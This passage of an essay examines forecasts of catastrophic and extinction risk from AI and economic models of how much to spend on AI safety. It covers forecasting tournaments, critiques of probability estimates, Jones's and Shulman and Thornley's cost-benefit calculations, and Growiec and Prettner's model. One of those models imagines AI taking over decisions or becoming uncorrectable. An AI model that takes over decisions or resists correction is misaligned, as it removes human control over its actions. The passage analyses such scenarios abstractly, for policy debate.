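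### Have the forecasters been right so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level that month. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology.

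Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the results do not favor either worried or unworried forecasters.

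The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that following the same people over time may help to separate real learning from noise. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert predicted in spring 2026 that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

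Mathematics provides another example. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

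Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe have not clearly risen as AI has become more capable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament said 12 percent, without any assumption about the speed of progress. The two panels contain different people, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

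### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should set all of these estimates aside. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways, none of which works for extinction from AI.

Most risk estimates rely on *induction*, or generalizing from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. But every case belongs to many classes. In 2015, a forecaster judging whether Greece would leave the euro could have treated an exit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of such negotiations fail but only 2 percent of countries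 withdraw from such agreements. One careful forecaster could then start with an estimate fifteen times another's, and neither could show from the records alone which class was right.

For car insurance, the choice of reference class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

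The second method is *deduction* from a trusted theory. It helps with asteroids. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rate of large ones, and physicists use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. We have no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption were right, they could not deduce from it whether humans would keep control.

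That leaves subjective judgment. A forecaster who cannot explain a number might still earn trust through a good track record, as superforecasters have in geopolitics. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is almost no help in judging forecasts of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That person would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, forecasting 1 percent for something that does not happen brings a penalty of only 0.0001. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably which forecaster is better would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common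 rule.

In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also object to restricting what people may do on the basis of these estimates, because a government owes people a reason for such restrictions and a number without a justification doesn't provide one. They would still let governments use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check.

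### What their critics can say

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one has derived a probability of extinction from AI the way astronomers derive one for an asteroid. Their policy conclusion is harder to defend. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader's comment on the essay objects that if nobody knows the risk, governments should also check that their policies would work well if it were high. As with the New York subway riders, any choice implies some judgment about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers, which assigns the burden of proof but doesn't settle how large the danger is.

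Governments often act on poor probability estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the 1986 *Challenger* launch, which killed the space shuttle's crew after engineers had warned against it. NASA had to decide whether to launch using expert judgment, without large statistical trials to rely on.

A range of estimates can be enough for some decisions, such as where to spend additional money. The tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. The disagreement did matter when they had to divide a total budget of $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, and the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first.

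People who exaggerate rare dangers are also easier to catch than the figure of a trillion forecasts suggests, because that figure depends on testing forecasters mostly on events that are not rare. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. With 1,000 such events, it would be about 1 in 23,000. Judges could therefore test people on batches of unlikely events, but they would still have to assume that skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

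Milestones offer a more relevant test, but they may not distinguish between the two sides' views. The tournament's report found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect much the same over the next few years, what happens in those years will not show which side is right about 2100.

Estimates for the other hazards have some of the same faults. There is no record of a nuclear war between countries with large arsenals, or of societies living at 4°C of warming. The experts in the tournament put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent, according to a comment on the Institute's announcement, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the experts' figure was 7.9 times as high. The gap is much larger for AI in percentage points, but the ratios are nearly the same. Anyone who rejects the AI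 estimates because of this much disagreement would therefore also have to reject those for extinction from nuclear war.

A different comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a problem that better forecasting would not remove. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be near zero, but canceling the mission would be a disaster. Forecasts for AI also include whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take. A government deciding whether to fund safety work needs to know whether a low estimate means that AI is harmless or that the safety work is expected to succeed.

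### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The argument might contain a bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

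P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk.

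A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also examined a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The argument put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year and had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. Five years after the collider started, two researchers found a gap. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but no one could have observed the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

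Physicists have given even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that a later collider, at CERN near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole. A mistake in the physics is so much more likely than this that the figure is almost useless as a guide to the total risk.

A flaw in an argument could make the true risk lower or higher than stated, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the stated probability is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, estimates near 100 percent should come down. Both effects matter for AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Someone who is 99.9 percent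 sure of an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, and would put the chance at 1 percent if the argument failed, should put the overall risk at 1 in 100,000. But allowing for flawed arguments hardly changes estimates like 0.38 or 3 percent, so it cannot settle the dispute between superforecasters and experts.

The correction also depends on a guess about how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for several independent arguments for safety, so that a single mistake cannot undermine all of them.

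### Which comparisons survive

Comparing one person's estimates for different hazards is safer than relying on any single estimate. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pathogens, so some of their general optimism or pessimism cancels out in the comparison. RAND's researchers declined to rank the hazards by probability, but a few comparisons are consistent across very different groups.

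Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI and nuclear war well above asteroids and volcanoes. The geological record confirms, independently of anyone's opinion, that the natural hazards are rare.

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts also rank AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk, but how far above is much less clear. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree that the risk from AI is roughly ten times that from nuclear war, but it is 100 times as high in Ord's own figures and about five times as high in the superforecasters'.

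The order reverses for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause one. Their median estimates make extinction from AI about 18 percent as likely as a catastrophe from AI, compared with about 2 percent for nuclear war. The AI experts' medians put the ratio for AI at 25 percent. Both groups therefore thought an AI catastrophe unusually likely to kill nearly everyone, which matters a lot to anyone who gives extinction extra weight.

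Estimates disagree on whether engineered pathogens are a greater risk than nuclear war. Ord put the risk from pathogens at 33 times that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about a seventh. AI's estimated share of the total risk also depends on how fast AI advances. The median expert in the 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, but about 30 percent if it is still only a capable assistant.

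## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommend?

A government can apply the same cost-benefit analysis to AI that it uses for railroad crossings, without deciding whether extinction is a special kind of loss. It needs a probability of catastrophe, a value for the lives of people alive today, and an estimate of how much a given amount of spending would reduce that probability. The researchers who have done this calculation for the United States conclude that the country should spend far more than it does on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

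### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by staying home and closing businesses. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI is at least as high as 0.3 percent, so a similar sacrifice to reduce that risk might be worthwhile.

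Jones puts little weight on this comparison, because it is not clear that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. The deaths also occurred despite the precautions, so the figures do not measure how many deaths the precautions prevented. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, that people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to make AI safer also protects everyone else.

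The value of a statistical life, for which Jones uses $10 million, is a firmer starting point. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per head in a year (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. But these amounts are the most anyone should pay to eliminate the whole risk, and a real program would remove only part of it.

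To allow for this, Jones builds a model with two periods. In the first, a person with income *y* spends an amount *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of that period, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Anyone who survives goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which is worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

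Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that comes from consumption, and β reduces the weight of the future slightly. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety costs as much in lost consumption as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges that condition into a simple formula, in which *s* is the share of income spent on safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

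*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks a value of at least 0.01 is plausible. At 0.01, spending 1 percent more would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. The *risk* is 1 percent. The *value of life* is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent.

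### The fuller results

The simple formula treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed. In the fuller model, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and no amount of spending removes all the risk. The baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk about ten years away and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

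On these assumptions, the model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Recommended spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
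| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, because even the first dollar then brings less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's model, the baseline recommendation drops to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

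When the paper appeared as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Jones kept its main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. In slides from August 2025, Jones ended with a lower figure, writing that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

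### A problem with the units

The largest of these figures are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years totals 1.58 years' GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. Each person would pay about $134,000 to lower their chance of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

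The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model's calculation of what the spending achieves includes ten years of payments, but its calculation of the cost includes only one year of lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the recommendation in the baseline case falls from 15.8 percent to zero.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still justify spending to reduce the risk from AI. With the units corrected and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the optimal amount in the model is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The result therefore depends heavily on whose forecast is used. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 would not justify any spending, and neither would the AI experts' 3 percent if most of that risk lies more than a decade away.

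The simple formula needs the same correction. About $1,000 per person, or 1.8 percent of a year's consumption, is the right total for the whole period. Over ten years, that comes to $100 per person a year, or $34 billion a year for the country.

The corrected formula still recommends spending at a 1 percent risk, but the corrected model does not, because they differ on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. In the formula, a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by the same proportion at any level of spending, which makes the first dollars extremely productive. In the model, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points, a benefit worth $38 billion in American lives saved.

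In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the effectiveness figure of 0.01. He also compared the $1,000 per person that it implies with the baseline result of about 16 percent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), prices a particular set of measures for the US government to fund over a decade against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

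They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring in that century is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

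Their measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. They also propose taking US missiles off high alert and funding research on AI safety. They put the total cost at $319.6 billion and round it up to $400 billion.

They then assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

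- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, because a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population.
- Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

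The benefits are therefore 1.6 times the costs. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. If officials instead valued each year in good health at $100,000, as some health economists do, the benefit would be $412 billion, which barely covers the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these numbers to work against their own conclusion. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a 3 percent discount rate and the department's central value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits reach $8 trillion, more than 20 times the costs.

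Their calculation is less informative about AI than it first appears. Pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion, and AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

The pandemic measures are also justified on grounds that do not depend on extinction. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument does not require forecasting an unprecedented event. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because AI has not yet caused a disaster of that size.

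### How much would the money have to achieve?

Both calculations depend on how far spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes a value. Shulman and Thornley support theirs with a thought experiment. They imagine a very large number of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand, which they call "a low bar." The thought experiment explains what a 0.1-point reduction in risk means, but it is not evidence that the package would achieve one.

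How much of the risk the package must remove to pass a cost-benefit test also depends on how large the risk is. On Ord's figures, it would have to remove about 5 percent. The superforecasters' median estimates imply only about a 0.9 percent chance per decade that one of these three hazards kills more than a tenth of humanity, and many such disasters would kill far fewer than 5 billion people, so the package would have to remove at least 11 percent.

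At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Dividing a program's cost by that figure gives the smallest reduction in the chance of everyone's death that would justify the program. For simplicity, the table ignores discounting and assumes that each program lasts ten years.

| Yearly spending | Reduction needed over ten years |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley budget for AI | 0.0003 points, or 1 in 340,000 |
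| $34 billion, from Jones's simple formula with the units corrected | 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 billion, from Jones's slides | 0.03 points, or 1 in 3,400 |
| $310 billion, 1 percent of GDP | 0.09 points, or 1 in 1,100 |
| $4.9 trillion, Jones's baseline of 15.8 percent of GDP | 1.4 points, or 1 in 70 |

The last row is impossible in Jones's baseline case, because the whole risk there is only 1 percent. The first row is much easier to meet. If the risk is 1 percent, spending $1 billion a year pays for itself by removing 1/3,400 of the risk. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the spending would have to remove about 1/34 of it. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that $310 billion a year would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile and still accept the case for $1 billion.

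Showing that a particular program meets these thresholds requires separate evidence. Engineers can measure how far a spacecraft has deflected an asteroid, as they did after NASA's DART mission in 2022. Chevalier notes that the technology for removing the AI risk is far less well defined. Lashkari draws a similar contrast with Covid-19, where the costs of the response and the deaths it was meant to prevent were both fairly clear. An AI safety project could also achieve nothing, or do harm if it made companies confident enough to release dangerous systems sooner.

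### The last dollar and the smallest country

A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if parts of it are not worth buying. Suppose that the first $200 billion of Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion delivers 80 percent of the benefit. On their cautious figures, it buys $517 billion of benefits. The second $200 billion buys only $129 billion, so the government should not spend it.

Shulman and Thornley themselves explain why later spending may achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

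This is a serious problem for the ratio of 1.6, but a much smaller one for the ratio of 20. On the more generous figures, a second half that delivered only a fifth of the benefits would still be worth $1.6 trillion. The dispute therefore depends on whether 0.1 or 0.5 points is closer to the truth. An uncertain estimate may as easily be too low as too high if the people who made it are unbiased. But people who propose a program are often optimistic about it, so an official would be right to ask for more evidence before relying on the higher figure.

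The answer also depends on which country is paying. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States. If it bought the whole package alone, the benefit to its own citizens would be about $129 billion, less than a third of the cost, even at the American value of a life. Many countries are smaller or poorer still. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could share the cost of measures that would be too expensive for any of them alone.

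That would require cooperation, which is hard to get because each country benefits from the others' safety research whether or not it contributes. Chevalier adds that if the United States restricted AI development instead, other countries might respond by developing it faster. AI companies face a similar problem. As Jones explained to Gilson, each company may think that slowing down would only let less careful rivals get ahead.

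### Does the value of one life extend to everyone?

Estimates of the value of a statistical life are often based on small risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove such a risk implies a value of $10 million, but could not pay that much to escape certain death because they do not have it. The usual figure therefore becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

This matters more for Jones than for Shulman and Thornley. Their package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is not very far from the reductions economists normally study, while Jones's $100,000 is the price of removing a risk of 1 in 100. Jones partly allows for this by assuming that each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last.

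Adding up individual deaths raises a different difficulty. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual, and Chevalier notes that Jones has to assume it is. People who buy a safer car expect their families and their country to go on if they die, so the price they pay doesn't show how much they would give to protect themselves, their families and their country all at once. Government spending suggests that this amount is no higher than the sum of individual valuations, although one might expect it to be.

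Chevalier tests this with asteroids. An asteroid that could cause civilization to collapse strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States. The combined yearly risk is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that US efforts have halved this risk, at a cost generously estimated at $3 billion. If each strike would kill the whole US population, halving the risk for ten years prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

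The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since an asteroid that destroys a city would not kill everyone in the country. Leaving out the smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below the usual value. Yet in a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defense.

Chevalier offers two explanations. The public may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may want more protection but have trouble judging whether the government is spending enough against a very rare danger. The second seems more likely, given the survey, and would apply even more strongly to AI, where the probability is disputed. In either case, low spending on asteroids does not show that governments are right to spend so little.

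### Compared with current spending

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly from a very low base. Shulman and Thornley put it at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate for 2020 of $10 million to $50 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic donors, lists grants of roughly $550 million in 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. One organization, Coefficient Giving, accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. The totals exclude what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

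The $1.8 billion that donors expect to give is already more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI in their package. By their standard, AI safety research may be less neglected than it was, although their case for pandemic measures is unaffected. The amount still falls far short of what Jones recommends. One percent of US GDP is about 170 times as much, and even the $34 billion from the corrected formula is 19 times as much.

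The United States spends about $300 million a year on defense against asteroids, according to Chevalier, or a sixth of what donors expect to spend on AI safety. It spends far more on climate change, between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP according to Lashkari, or roughly $190 billion to $370 billion at today's GDP. Spending on AI at the level Jones recommends would therefore be ordinary by the standards of climate policy. But much climate spending buys things people would want anyway, such as electricity, whereas AI safety research may have few other uses.

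It is also unclear how anyone could spend one percent of GDP on AI safety. That is more than all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, which was $285.9 billion according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A government that tried to spend it all on safety research would soon run out of qualified researchers, and later projects would probably achieve much less than the first ones.

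The main cost of making AI safer may be the benefits lost when development slows, rather than spending on research. Jones considered in one paper whether AI's benefits justify the danger, and in a later one takes its development as given and asks how much to spend on safety. Lashkari doubts that the two questions can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. A rule that delayed a powerful new system by a year might cost the government little to enforce, but the public would lose a year of whatever benefits the system would have brought.

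## How do the benefits of AI change the calculation?

RAND's researchers recommended judging AI by its net risk, because stopping it would also mean giving up its benefits. By that measure, even a very dangerous system can be worth building. Suppose a new system has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, but if it works it will prevent the deaths of 3 percent of them. In expectation, it would cause 160 million deaths and prevent about 235 million, so someone who counts only deaths would build it.

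AI's benefits and dangers may also be harder to separate than those of fossil fuels, which other energy sources can replace. Jones points out that an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones deliberately chose a generous growth rate and calls the risk figure "completely made up."

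Jones values a year of life at $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. At first the left side is 1% × 6, or 6 percent, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the left side would be 12 percent and society should stop at once.

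Even at a 1 percent risk, society should stop eventually. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The time to stop is when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a *coefficient of risk aversion*:

- At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way.
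- At 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent.
- At 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27 percent and a total risk of 2 percent.

The acceptable risk falls sharply because any coefficient of risk aversion above 1 limits how much satisfaction wealth can bring. With Jones's numbers and a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today, and few people would risk their lives for that gain.

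### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, everyone may die immediately, but if they survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

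| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are also what extinction takes away.

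Most of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year. Adding the 1 percent death rate makes the future worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life, for each person now alive. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. With a 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years, the expected value is still 50, so even someone who cared nothing about extra wealth should accept a risk up to that level. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the same calculation would give a limit of about 5 percent.

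Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. At a coefficient of 2 and with infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction then destroys a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

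Jones doesn't claim to settle whether to shut AI down. The models leave out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree and would therefore accept less risk.

### A planner who would usually refuse

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and reach a much more cautious conclusion. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two worlds for humanity. In one, humans keep control and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions and growth is much faster, but the AI's goals may conflict with human survival.

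The baseline assumes growth of 30 percent a year under AI, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk aversion of 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. The limit rises to 45 percent at a risk aversion of 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent at 2.

They also consider extinction that comes later, for instance because an AI that started with good goals could not be corrected when circumstances changed. In the baseline case, the planner would build an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as consumption grew, the planner would never build the AI.

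The 0.28 percent is so low mainly because of the assumption that people are already very well off. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5 percent of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could give them, so AI could add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's models. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16 percent.

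Jones's value is better supported than the other because it comes from what people actually give up for safety, although it is less reliable for a risk as large as 16 percent. This model doesn't give enough support for the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it.

The baseline also leaves out longer lives. The gain in Jones's model comes from curing ordinary diseases, which kill people every year whether or not humanity is in danger. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could increase other dangers as well as reduce them, and that the risk of extinction from other causes is too small for AI to lower it by much. This misses most of Jones's point because it doesn't address deaths from disease.

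### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Ordinary deaths are also central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Opponents of building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans, often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery but will die of the disease. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

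Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

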